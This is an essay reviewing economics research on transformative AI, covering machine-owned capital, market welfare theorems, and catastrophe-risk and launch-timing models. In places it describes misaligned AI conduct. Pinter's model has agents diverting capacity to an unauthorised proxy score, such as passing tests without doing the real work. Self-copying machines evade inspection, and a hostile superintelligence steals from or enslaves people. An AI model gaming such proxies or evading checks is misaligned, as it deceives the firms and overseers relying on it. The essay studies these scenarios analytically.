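*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that cheaper machine-made goods don't always raise the price of land. Suppose people spend $40 of every $100 on such goods and divide the other $60 in fixed proportions between land and everything else. The price of the goods then falls by 90%. If people buy five times as many, they spend only $20 on them and have $80 left, so land prices rise by a third. If they buy 20 times as many, they spend $80 and have $20 left, so land prices fall by two thirds.

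Song's result counts against the claim that AI must make land expensive, but it concerns buyers who consume the goods. If machines use land to build more machines, their demand for land has no natural limit. Past growth hasn't raised natural resources' small share of income, but until now the final buyers have been people, whose demand for food is limited.

Energy could become scarce sooner than land. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) models energy demand that grows by 15 percent a year with AI, compared with 2 percent without it. Over 50 years, demand would grow 2.7-fold at the slower rate and more than 1,000-fold at the faster one. Both rates are assumptions, and rising prices would probably slow demand long before then. The paper calls solar power collected in space the obvious next step, which would ease competition on Earth.

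Cheap goods wouldn't make up for a shortage of necessities. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a world with plenty of virtual entertainment and pleasant drugs, but where companies no longer find it worthwhile to supply some of what people need to survive. A fertiliser factory, for instance, has to sell enough to cover its fixed costs. If people could afford only half that amount, the factory might close or switch to making chemicals for chip factories, and then even people with some money couldn't buy its fertiliser.

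### Would human owners stay in charge?

Davidson asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why machines should own capital at all. A person can tell an AI to earn as much as possible and then never interfere. That AI can compete just as well as one that keeps its profits, so competition gives people a reason to hand over decisions but not ownership. This is the best reply to the two-owner scenario, which depends on machines somehow acquiring their first 1 percent. Davidson thinks the more likely danger is that a few people end up with most of the power.

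AI systems might not be able to build up capital by saving their wages. If an AI's computing costs $1 an hour and it can earn $3, running more copies is profitable until competition pushes the wage down to $1, which leaves nothing to save. A commenter objected that companies face competition too, and some still earn more than their costs and reinvest the difference. A rich admirer could also leave a fortune to an AI. Once an AI owned capital, low wages would no longer keep it from accumulating more.

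Davidson adds that people could easily tax AI income at more than 50 percent. In the example, a 50 percent tax would slow the growth of machine-owned capital to 9 percent a year, so it would catch up with human-owned capital in about 123 years instead of 39. To keep the human share from falling, the tax would have to be about 72 percent. He also suggests giving everyone capital and letting them spend only the returns. That would protect their income, but if they spent all the returns, their capital wouldn't grow, and machine-owned capital would catch up in about 28 years.

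People could keep their property and still lose control of it. In reply to Davidson, Kulveit pointed to Britain's tax office, which collects money in the king's name though the king has almost no say in how it is spent. Another commenter answered that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown. If human owners are like kings, they might well notice the danger and fight back.

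An owner who only wants an income may not mind losing control, as most shareholders already leave decisions to managers. But people who live on dividends depend more than workers do on courts and governments to protect their property, because someone who loses a pension or investments may have no wages to live on.

### Whose wants would the economy serve?

Alexander's main reason for optimism was that production begins with human wants. He accepted that a rich donor might set up an automated charity with a fixed goal, such as mathematical research, but thought it would have little effect if it held only 0.1 percent of the money. That is true if the charity spends its income, but if it reinvested everything, as the software in the example does, it would own as much as everyone else combined after about 59 years.

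Such an owner might prevail. Patel argued in the interview that AI systems and AI-run firms that grow will become more common than those that don't, whatever their makers intended, just as evolution favoured animals that reproduced. Imas said he would have no reason to expect a fully independent AI to prefer dealing with people.

Human wants could have the same result. Trammell mentioned people who would like to fill the universe with monuments to themselves, compete for political or religious influence, or create vast numbers of happy beings. An economy that built monuments for one man would serve a human want, but everyone else might get nothing from it.

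Such people exist already and haven't taken over. Imas pointed out that rich industrialists often wanted admiration, so they bought things and built libraries. They also died, and their heirs or foundations spent the money. These are good reasons to doubt that a human fortune will grow forever, but they don't apply to software, which doesn't die and leave its money to heirs.

Imas expects returns to fall once people have enough machine-made goods. Lower returns would slow an owner who has to sell to people, but not one that only wants more machines. If one robot can make 100 others in a year, an owner that only wants machines gets a return of nearly 10,000 percent measured in robots, even if the robots would sell for very little.

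The most direct defence would be a law against machines owning property. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes almost the opposite, a legal form for AI agents called the A-corp. It considers the objection that A-corps would speed up human disempowerment, and replies that the returns from automation have to go somewhere. People could still vote, regulate AI and redistribute the money, especially to those who had lost their jobs.

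This answer works only while governments respond to voters, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that responsiveness to weaken. Banning machines from owning capital would be safer because there would be no legal machine fortunes to redistribute. But the ban would have to cover trusts, companies without active human owners and people who sign on a machine's behalf, and it would need constant enforcement. If machines evaded the ban and held 0.1 percent of all capital instead of 1 percent, then reinvested freely, catching up would take them only about 20 years longer.

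## Would markets and trade protect people from AI with other aims?

Markets already include people who care nothing for their customers, as machines with aims of their own might. A baker who wants only money still bakes good bread, because people won't pay for bad bread. According to the first welfare theorem in economics, trade among self-interested people leads, under certain conditions, to an efficient result, meaning that nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off.

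The conditions are demanding. Everything that matters to people must have a price, including pollution and danger. No buyer or seller may be large enough to influence prices. Buyers must know what they want and what they are getting, and they must always want a little more of something. Even if all these conditions hold, the outcome may be efficient without being fair. An economy in which one man owns everything and everyone else starves is efficient if feeding them would mean giving up anything he values.

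*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) examines how AI affects these conditions. The theorem assumes that only people make choices, but AI systems can now choose on people's behalf. If an AI shopper misjudges what its owner wants, she can end up with the wrong things even when every market works smoothly. Perrier derives a limit on this loss. If the AI's valuation of any purchase is always within $5 of its real value to her, she loses at most $10, because the AI may overvalue what it buys by $5 and undervalue the best alternative by $5. A seller's AI that changes what people want does a different kind of harm, which prices don't include.

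Mistakes by AI shopping agents can also distort prices for everyone else. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that independent random errors cancel out in a large market. But if a million shoppers use the same AI model that favours one marketplace, prices there will reflect the model's bias as well as what people want.

### Machines that copy themselves

An economy in which machines build machines is a harder test for the theorem. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models one in which each machine turns electricity into output. Its software uses a fixed amount of that output to make copies of itself, and the rest becomes goods for people. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug it. In the efficient state, each machine makes exactly one copy, which replaces it.

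Now a copying error produces a machine that makes slightly more than one copy of itself. If people fully understand every machine's software, the theorem holds. Buyers won't pay for the faulty machine's copies, so its owner has no reason to give it electricity to make extra ones, and the fault doesn't spread.

If people can't tell the machines apart, a faulty one gets as much electricity as the others and makes more copies of itself. Its descendants replace the other machines, and machines that copy themselves even more can then replace them. In the only stable outcome, all the electricity goes to machines that make machines, and people consume nothing.

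The same thing happens even if people can inspect the machines almost perfectly. Suppose inspectors count each machine's copies with an error of up to 10 percent, with larger errors steadily rarer. Buyers reject the copies of any machine whose count is more than 10 percent too high, since no sound machine could produce that reading. Inspectors catch a machine that makes 5 percent too many copies 12.5 percent of the time, so it leaves an average of 1.05 × 0.875, or 0.92, accepted copies, and its line dies out. But they catch a machine that makes 1 percent too many only 0.5 percent of the time, so it leaves an average of 1.005 accepted copies and its line spreads.

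Better inspection doesn't change the final outcome in the model, but it delays it a great deal. In this example, the fastest-spreading fault would need roughly 2,800 generations to spread from one machine in a million to half of them. If the inspectors' error were ten times smaller, it would need about 280,000. Even 2,800 generations would take 14,000 years for robots that replace themselves every five years, but less than eight years for software that copies itself daily. A population that makes 1 percent too many copies is also still far from making only copies.

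A stricter rule could stop the spread altogether. If inspectors rejected every copy from a machine whose measured count was more than 8 percent too high, they would waste about 2 percent of the sound copies, but the machine with 1 percent too many would fall behind the sound ones. A regulator could be that strict, but buyers in the model have no reason to be, because in equilibrium they believe that every such reading is a measurement error.

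The result also depends on machines copying their own code onto everything they build and people being unable to change it. At present, companies largely decide which AI models to copy. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, so selection among AI systems needn't give them the selfish drives of animals. By contrast, Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) reports on a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that predicts an era of "evolvable AI". The danger Ely and Szentes describe would become much more realistic if AI agents trained and launched their successors without human review.

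### When checking costs more than the work

Ely and Szentes treat the accuracy of inspection as given, but accurate inspection costs money. Catalini and colleagues, whose "Hollow Economy" appeared in the previous section, expect the cost of automating a task to fall quickly as computing gets cheaper. They expect the cost of verifying the result to fall more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They sort work into four zones.

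| | People can afford to check the result | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the runaway risk zone, a firm can have good reasons to use AI without checking its work. Suppose AI writes a safety manual for $10 and an engineer would charge $200 to check it. One manual in fifty contains a serious mistake, which costs the firm $1,000 and injured workers $19,000. The firm doesn't check, because checking would save it only $20 per manual on average, but it should, because the average saving for the firm and workers together would be $400, twice the engineer's fee.

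Catalini and colleagues call the hidden harm to others a "Trojan Horse" externality and recommend making firms liable for it. If the firm had to compensate the workers, it would pay the engineer. Liability works less well for a disaster so large that the firm would go bankrupt before paying for the damage.

Using a second AI to check the first is cheaper but can give false confidence. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of mistakes, 1 percent get past both when their misses are independent, but 10 percent do when they miss the same ones. The supply of human checkers may also shrink, because people learn to judge work by first doing its routine parts, which AI is taking over. Experts speed this up when they write down what they know to train AI.

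The paper predicts a widening gap but doesn't measure one. Checking doesn't always take human time, since a computer can run thousands of tests on a program in minutes.

### If redistribution comes first

An efficient market outcome may still leave most people poor. The second welfare theorem states that if preferences and technology meet certain conditions, a government can instead reach any efficient outcome it chooses by redistributing wealth and then leaving the rest to markets. Many proposals for sharing the gains from AI, such as giving everyone shares before wages fall, rest on this theory.

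A second paper by Perrier (2026), *Post-AGI Economies*, lists seven conditions that the usual proof needs in an economy with superintelligence. One is that nobody manipulates people's preferences after they receive their money and before they spend it. Suppose a government gives every household $10,000 so that it can afford a decent home. A seller's AI then persuades half of them that they would rather have its virtual companions. Every purchase is voluntary, but the outcome isn't the one the government chose.

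Another condition is that society has settled which AI systems count as having interests of their own. If some do, "efficient" changes meaning, because making them worse off counts as a loss. Rules for copying AI systems matter too. A fund that divides $100 million equally among a million people and 1,000 AI systems would give each about $99.90. If every AI system then turns itself into 1,000 copies and each copy gets a share, people's total share falls to half the fund.

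Perrier also requires protection for rights that money can't replace. If no sum would persuade someone to accept constant surveillance, a cash transfer can't compensate her for it, so the law has to protect her privacy directly. The other conditions concern the shape of the possible outcomes, AI systems whose preferences change with the context, and the government's ability to verify what happened.

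These are conditions for one standard proof, so markets wouldn't necessarily fail if one of them didn't hold. Perrier also doesn't claim that any present AI system is conscious. But the paper gives a good reason to doubt that markets could be left alone after a single redistributive payment.

### An AI agent with two aims

Prices might still restrain an AI system that has partly the wrong aims. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a working paper by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines how well they would do so. In his model, each firm hands its computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns a "proxy score". A coding agent, for example, might spend its time on passing tests without writing the software the firm needs. The agent tries to maximise

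m × profit + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

The second part is the score. It rises with b, the capacity the agent diverts from useful work, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. ψ (psi) measures how much the agent cares about the score, and b₀ determines how quickly the extra reward shrinks. The variable m is the average share of profit that will survive a possible disaster.

When agents divert capacity from useful work, that work becomes scarcer and more valuable. Firms also want fewer workers to go with it, so wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work even more profitable. In Pinter's main example, if all agents halve their useful work, one more unit of it becomes 74 percent more valuable, compared with 59 percent if wages stayed the same. Because each agent cares about profit as well as its score, this gives it a reason to return to useful work.

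But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that hits all firms. Pinter cites a July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as a reminder that an agent's unauthorised actions can harm other firms. A disaster destroys profits, but by then the agent has earned its score. If agents expect a lot of diversion, they expect little profit to survive, so they have less reason to do useful work, which can make their expectation come true.

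The table shows the three possible outcomes in the example, where a disaster destroys 99 percent of output. If no agent diverted anything, output and consumption would both be 100.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Output before any disaster | Average human consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99 | 86 |
| 35% | 83% | 92 | 16 |
| 87% | 99% | 66 | 1.5 |

The middle outcome is unstable, because a small change in what agents expect would lead to one of the other two. The technology and the agents' aims are the same in the good outcome and the bad one, so an economy could look safe for years and still be able to shift to a much worse equilibrium. This feedback would disappear if a disaster reduced the agent's score as much as it reduced profit.

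The restraint also requires the agent to care at least a little about profit. An agent that cared only about its score would divert everything, whatever useful work was worth. Pinter's main model also assumes that firms need both people and AI. In another version, tasks that require workers account for 55 percent of output instead of 65. Lower wages then restrain the agents less, but diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 percent of capacity because useful AI work pays better. Output rises by about 5 percent and wages fall by 11 percent.

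### Too much investment or too little

Investors in this model can build more AI than is good for people. In Pinter's one-sector example, they install 1 unit of capacity, although people would be best off with about 0.86.

An individual investor correctly predicts what her own AI agent will do, but she ignores three effects on everyone else that are negligible for one investor but substantial for all investors together. First, when all firms expand, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable and agents divert more. Second, the extra diversion raises the risk of disaster, which encourages still more diversion. Third, people are more likely to suffer the disaster itself.

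In an economy with two sectors, companies can invest too little in AI in one of them. Suppose people want software and devices together, and software agents divert 61 percent of their capacity while device agents divert only 0.25 percent. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The higher price draws software agents back to useful work. Each extra unit of device capacity lowers total diversion by 0.02 units, while each extra unit of software capacity raises it by 0.63. A device maker has no reason to count the useful work it brings about in another industry, so it invests too little.

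This exception depends on the two goods being hard to substitute for each other. Pinter also varied the agents' aims in 27 ways, and a small expansion of device capacity made people better off in 25 of them. A government would struggle to know in which industry to charge for AI capacity and in which to encourage it. A small equal charge on both is easier to defend because it helped in all 27 cases.

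Firms can also pay for checks that make it harder for agents to earn the score. More checking alone doesn't always help, because it raises useful output and wages, and higher wages make useful AI work less profitable. But in the one-sector model, moving a little money from new capacity to checking makes people better off. This result fits Catalini and colleagues' advice to expand verification along with AI.

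Nobody has measured how much capacity real agents divert in this sense. Pinter therefore asked four AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to estimate the main quantities for 10,000 imaginary software firms over one year, and collected three answers from each. Their central estimates imply that agents divert 1 to 6.6 percent of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common disaster is 0.1 to 1.3 percent. The average loss would be about 0.01 to 0.24 percent of output a year. With these estimates, there is only one equilibrium, and the feedback through shared risk adds almost nothing.

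This is reassuring but weak evidence. The low diversion came mostly from the models' own answers, and they were judging systems like themselves. Two of the 36 scenarios they proposed imply chances of disaster of 68 and 83 percent. Pinter could also produce three equilibria again by combining values within the ranges of a single answer. The survey assumed that the agents' abilities stayed the same, so it provides little evidence about superintelligence.

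### Why a hostile superintelligence might leave people something

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers an AI that places no value on human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc it needs from the people who own it or steal it.

While governments are still strong enough to punish the AI, it buys what it wants instead of stealing it, provided the threat of punishment is believable. If a theft costs people $10 million and punishing the AI costs them $4 million, they will punish it. If punishing it costs $15 million, they won't, and the AI can steal $10 million at a time. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish and gives three reasons why it still might not take everything.

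People might be able to escape to a rival AI that takes less. Suppose they produce 100 tons of zinc a year. If the local AI takes it all, many of them leave, and it gets only 20 tons a year from then on. If it takes 50, they stay. Stealing everything gains it 50 tons this year and costs it 30 tons in every later year. It will hold back if it values a ton next year at 62.5 percent or more of a ton today. Thompson's general condition is

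δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ (delta) is that percentage, S is what the AI gets by taking everything, s is what it gets each year afterwards, and T is what it gets each year if it holds back.

An AI with no rival has an interest in people's future output. People have no reason to produce more if the AI takes everything, so it gains more by taxing them than by robbing them. This holds only if the AI is patient. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

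The AI may also have only one chance to deal with people, perhaps because another AI will soon take its place. It then has no reason to preserve their output. But it can't steal zinc that nobody has dug up, so people can produce just enough for themselves until it pays them in advance. If buying the zinc is worth 60 to the AI and using its time elsewhere is worth 30, it will pay in advance as long as it discounts the later delivery by no more than half.

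Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI is impatient. A powerful AI with bad aims would therefore not necessarily destroy everyone at once, contrary to a common assumption. But people could be left with very little. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery, in which a patient AI would feed, educate and treat its slaves only as far as that raised their output.

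The escape argument works only if rivals compete. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence of the same from German petrol stations. If simple programs can do this, superintelligent ones could probably agree not to compete for people. People also have to be able to take their livelihood with them, which those who depend on a zinc mine, for example, can't do.

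Trade on credit is also risky, because an AI strong enough to seize zinc is strong enough to take back its payment after the delivery. Thompson's model leaves out this possibility. The risk is smaller if people use up the payment before they deliver the zinc, for example as medical treatment.

### When machines don't need what people make

All three arguments assume that people have something the AI can't get more cheaply without them. Thompson expects this because of comparative advantage. Computing power may be worth more in other work, as in Restrepo's account of wages, so the AI would gain by leaving the mining to people.

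Comparative advantage explains why the AI would use people's labour if they were there anyway, but not why it would leave them the land, energy and water they live on. Suppose a miner produces 10 tons of zinc a year, and machines could produce 50 tons with the resources that support her. The AI would get more zinc by evicting her and giving those resources to the machines than by taking everything she produces.

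A more patient AI may then be more likely to replace people. Suppose it collects 50 tons a year in tax, and replacing everyone with machines would take 300 tons up front and yield 80 tons a year. An AI that discounts the future at 20 percent a year values the extra 30 tons a year at 150 tons, less than the 300 it would have to spend, so it keeps the people. An AI that discounts at 5 percent values the same gain at 600 tons, so it replaces them. In Thompson's model, patience protects people because the AI can't invest in replacing them.

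Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect. People could pay it to do less damage, and they would have more reason to pay as the damage grew, but they might not have enough money. Suppose an AI can save $1 billion by letting its data centres heat a valley until nobody can live there, and the residents own $200 million between them. They can't pay enough to stop it, however much they value their home. If the AI can take the $200 million, they have nothing to bargain with. Economists who counted the AI's interests could even call the outcome efficient, because saving the valley would leave the AI worse off.

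## Would the gains be worth the risk of catastrophe?

If neither markets nor governments can restrain a hostile superintelligence, building one risks everyone's life for wealth and better medicine. Governments weigh lives against money when they decide, for example, whether a safer road junction is worth its cost. American agencies generally value a life at about $10 million, based on how much people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

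A 40-year-old American can expect to live about 40 more years, so each year is worth about $250,000. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares this with average consumption of about $40,000 a year and concludes that a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

### How much risk can wealth justify?

Suppose a woman can keep consuming as much as she does today, or take a gamble that will either kill her or make her far richer. In the table, death has a value of 0 and her life today has a value of 6. Her consumption as a multiple of today's is c, and its natural logarithm, ln c, rises by about 0.7 whenever c doubles.

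| Step | Curvature of 1 | Curvature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of consuming c | 6 + ln c | 7 − 1/c |
| Utility today (c = 1) | 6 + 0 = 6 | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| Utility if she wins | 55 times today's consumption: 6 + 4 = 10 | Unlimited wealth: 7 − 0 = 7 |
| She should gamble if | (1 − risk) × 10 > 6 | (1 − risk) × 7 > 6 |
| Largest acceptable risk | 1 − 6/10 = 40% | 1 − 6/7 = 14% |

A large enough rise in consumption could justify almost any risk if the curvature is 1, but with a curvature of 2, her utility can never exceed 7, a sixth above its current level. In that case, a tenfold rise in consumption would justify a risk of 13 percent, and even an unlimited rise would justify only about 14 percent.

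Jones applies the same reasoning to a society that decides how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use permanently raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. At first, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so the 1 percent risk is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer. Once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and society should stop.

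| Curvature | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The 33 percent in the first row is the point at which another year of the gamble is no longer worthwhile, even though the gamble as a whole still is. It is lower than the 40 percent in the woman's gamble because 40 percent is the point at which the whole gamble is no better than refusing it.

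If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the first year's risk is already as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, so society should never switch the AI on, whichever of the three curvatures is right. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. Nobody can tell a yearly risk of 1 percent from one of 2 percent, so a government can't use the model to decide what to do, but the model shows how much the decision depends on that difference.

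### What longer lives change

In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately. The table shows the largest risk worth taking, with and without medical advances that double life expectancy to 200 years.

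| Curvature | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, double lifespan | Infinite wealth, same lifespan | Infinite wealth, double lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a curvature of 2, the whole future is worth 325 on the model's scale without AI and 350 if AI makes people infinitely rich, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/350, or 7 percent. That is half the 14 percent in the woman's gamble, because people in this model would also get richer without AI. If AI also doubles lifespans, the future is worth 467 and the acceptable risk rises to 30 percent. Extinction takes away years of life too, and an extra year, unlike an extra car, doesn't lose its value as people get richer.

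Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the extinction risk worth accepting. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the threshold for infinite wealth with a curvature of 2 falls from 7 to 3 percent if lifespans stay the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If lifespans double, the threshold rises from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. Part of that rise comes from population growth, since the model keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. In a simpler case with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

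These thresholds are based on the assumption that society must either accept today's risk or give up AI. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends the model to let society pause for safety work. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found cases where a pause was the best choice.

### How much should society spend on safety?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what people would pay to make AI safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's GDP to fight Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

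The paper's main case assumes a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. It also assumes that safety work can at most halve this risk, and that spending a year's GDP on it would lower the risk to 0.75 percent. The paper concludes that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety work every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is too small or safety work achieves too little.

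The 15.8 percent looks like a mistake. The paper estimates that removing all the removable risk is worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158 percent. The model includes the benefit of ten years of safety work but the cost of only one year of lost consumption. With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend in the main case is zero.

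Large spending is still justified if the risk is higher. With the full cost included and the other assumptions unchanged, a risk of 5 percent justifies spending about 8 percent of GDP a year. Even a risk of 1 percent justifies spending almost 3 percent of GDP if the lives of one future generation are also counted.

Jones told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on safety research, which is far more than anyone spends now. By the corrected calculation, spending that much would be justified only if the risk of catastrophe were about 2.6 percent, or if safety research achieved more per dollar than the model assumes. The second condition is plausible because the first few billion dollars can go to the most promising projects.

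### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts years of life instead of money. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient, but the disease will if left untreated. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for ageing and most illnesses.

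People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching superintelligence therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which means that the risk of extinction must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If medicine added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. The general formula is

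risk < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is. If people lived 60 more years instead of 40 and each year was twice as good, the threshold would be 1 − (1/60)/(2/40), or two thirds.

The 97 percent threshold depends on valuing a year of life in the year 3000 as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, which Bostrom uses in many of his later calculations, 40 years of life are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 years are worth about 33. The threshold then falls to 44 percent.

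The threshold falls much further if the medical gains are doubtful. Suppose a successful superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of giving people 1,400 years of life, and otherwise they live as long as they would have anyway. Without discounting, the threshold is still 77 percent, because even a small chance of 1,400 years accounts for most of the average lifespan. With discounting at 3 percent, the threshold is 7 percent.

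The calculation is the same if the treatment is certain to work but only the richest tenth of people get it. The other nine tenths would then be risking their lives for nothing, unless they gained in some other way. The average of 1,400 years doesn't show this unequal split, which deserves more attention given the earlier sections on ownership.

Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom allows for this with a curvature for years of life, usually 0.26. At 0.26, a person would take the gamble only if the chance of dying was below 40 percent. This adjustment lowers the thresholds, but has far less effect than Jones's curvature of 2 has on the value of wealth.

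### Launch now or wait?

A patient who would benefit from an operation may still do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. In Bostrom's basic model of timing, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table applies the formula without discounting.

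| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety work is slow, because people keep dying in the meantime, and a short wait is enough if safety work is fast. In the middle case, launching today with a 50 percent risk of catastrophe would give people 700 years on average. That is far more than 40, so the launch passes the 97 percent test, but waiting nine years would give them about 910 years. Launching just because the risk is below 97 percent would therefore be a bad choice even by the model's own standard.

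The model also overstates the harm of waiting. It uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which comes from assuming a life expectancy of 40 years and the same risk of death every year. The actual rate is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people die late in life. At real death rates, the best delay in the middle case is roughly twice as long, and the risk at launch is about 8 percent instead of 19.

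Discounting the future usually favors waiting, because it shrinks the value of the centuries of life that a successful launch would add. But if life after the launch would also be much better, discounting can favor moving faster, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a system they could launch, because researchers could then test the system itself and use it to help with their work. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. He recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the necessary capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In several of his scenarios, it is even better to speed up the earlier stage to reach the productive pause sooner.

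Nobody has observed such a burst, though, so the case for speeding up has to assume that one would happen. It also requires that someone can stop at the right moment. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead over its rivals, because that pause ends on its own when they catch up. But he estimates that today's leads are only a few months. Governments could impose a longer pause, but that might drive the work into secret or military projects, let chips accumulate and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities later, or become a permanent ban.

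Safety tests could replace a fixed date. In Bostrom's model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes three tests in a row about half the time. Such tests can expose a very risky system but can barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, and that difference determines the answer in many of the cases above.

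### Whose lives count, and who agreed?

The surgery comparison counts only people alive now. If everyone died, the calculated loss would be about 40 years per person, with nothing added for the generations who would never be born. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to leaving out future generations. He finds it especially surprising from Bostrom, whose earlier papers helped found longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should strongly influence decisions today.

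Bostrom has replied to such criticism that he doesn't consider this view correct by itself. He thinks it may be one part of a fuller moral view, and that it is worth knowing what each part implies. He also argues that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

That describes most government budgets fairly well, but citizens alive today also care about what happens after they die. Many want grandchildren, or want humanity to continue. Bostrom argues that concern for family roughly cancels out, since old people may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. Häggström points out that this covers only relatives who are already alive. The wish for humanity to survive doesn't cancel out in the same way, and Bostrom accepts that it would need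 a separate analysis.

Häggström also objects that a company launching superintelligence would risk eight billion lives without the consent that a heart patient gives before surgery. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people, if asked, would reject even a 1 percent risk of dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He may be right, but people accept small risks of death when they drive, so it would be better to ask them.

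Other critics point out that people might get longer lives without superintelligence, for example through medical research with narrower AI. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would make a longer delay worthwhile, but notes that progress has been slow and that new treatments need years of trials. Critics also worry about futures worse than extinction, such as a small group using obedient AI to rule everyone else forever. The basic formula counts every outcome except extinction as a success, including these.

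Bostrom says in the paper that he considers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström calls that passage "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere calculations. He worries that the paper will encourage powerful people who are already racing ahead, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. Bostrom also writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. That disclaimer is clear, but more people will hear a slogan that begins with "swift" than will hear the conditions attached to it.

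### How large is the risk?

*The Economics of Transformative AI* lists experts' guesses at the chance of catastrophe, which range from about 0 percent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to about 100 percent for Yudkowsky. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's highest award with LeCun, are at about 20 and 50 percent. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are between 10 and 25 percent. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

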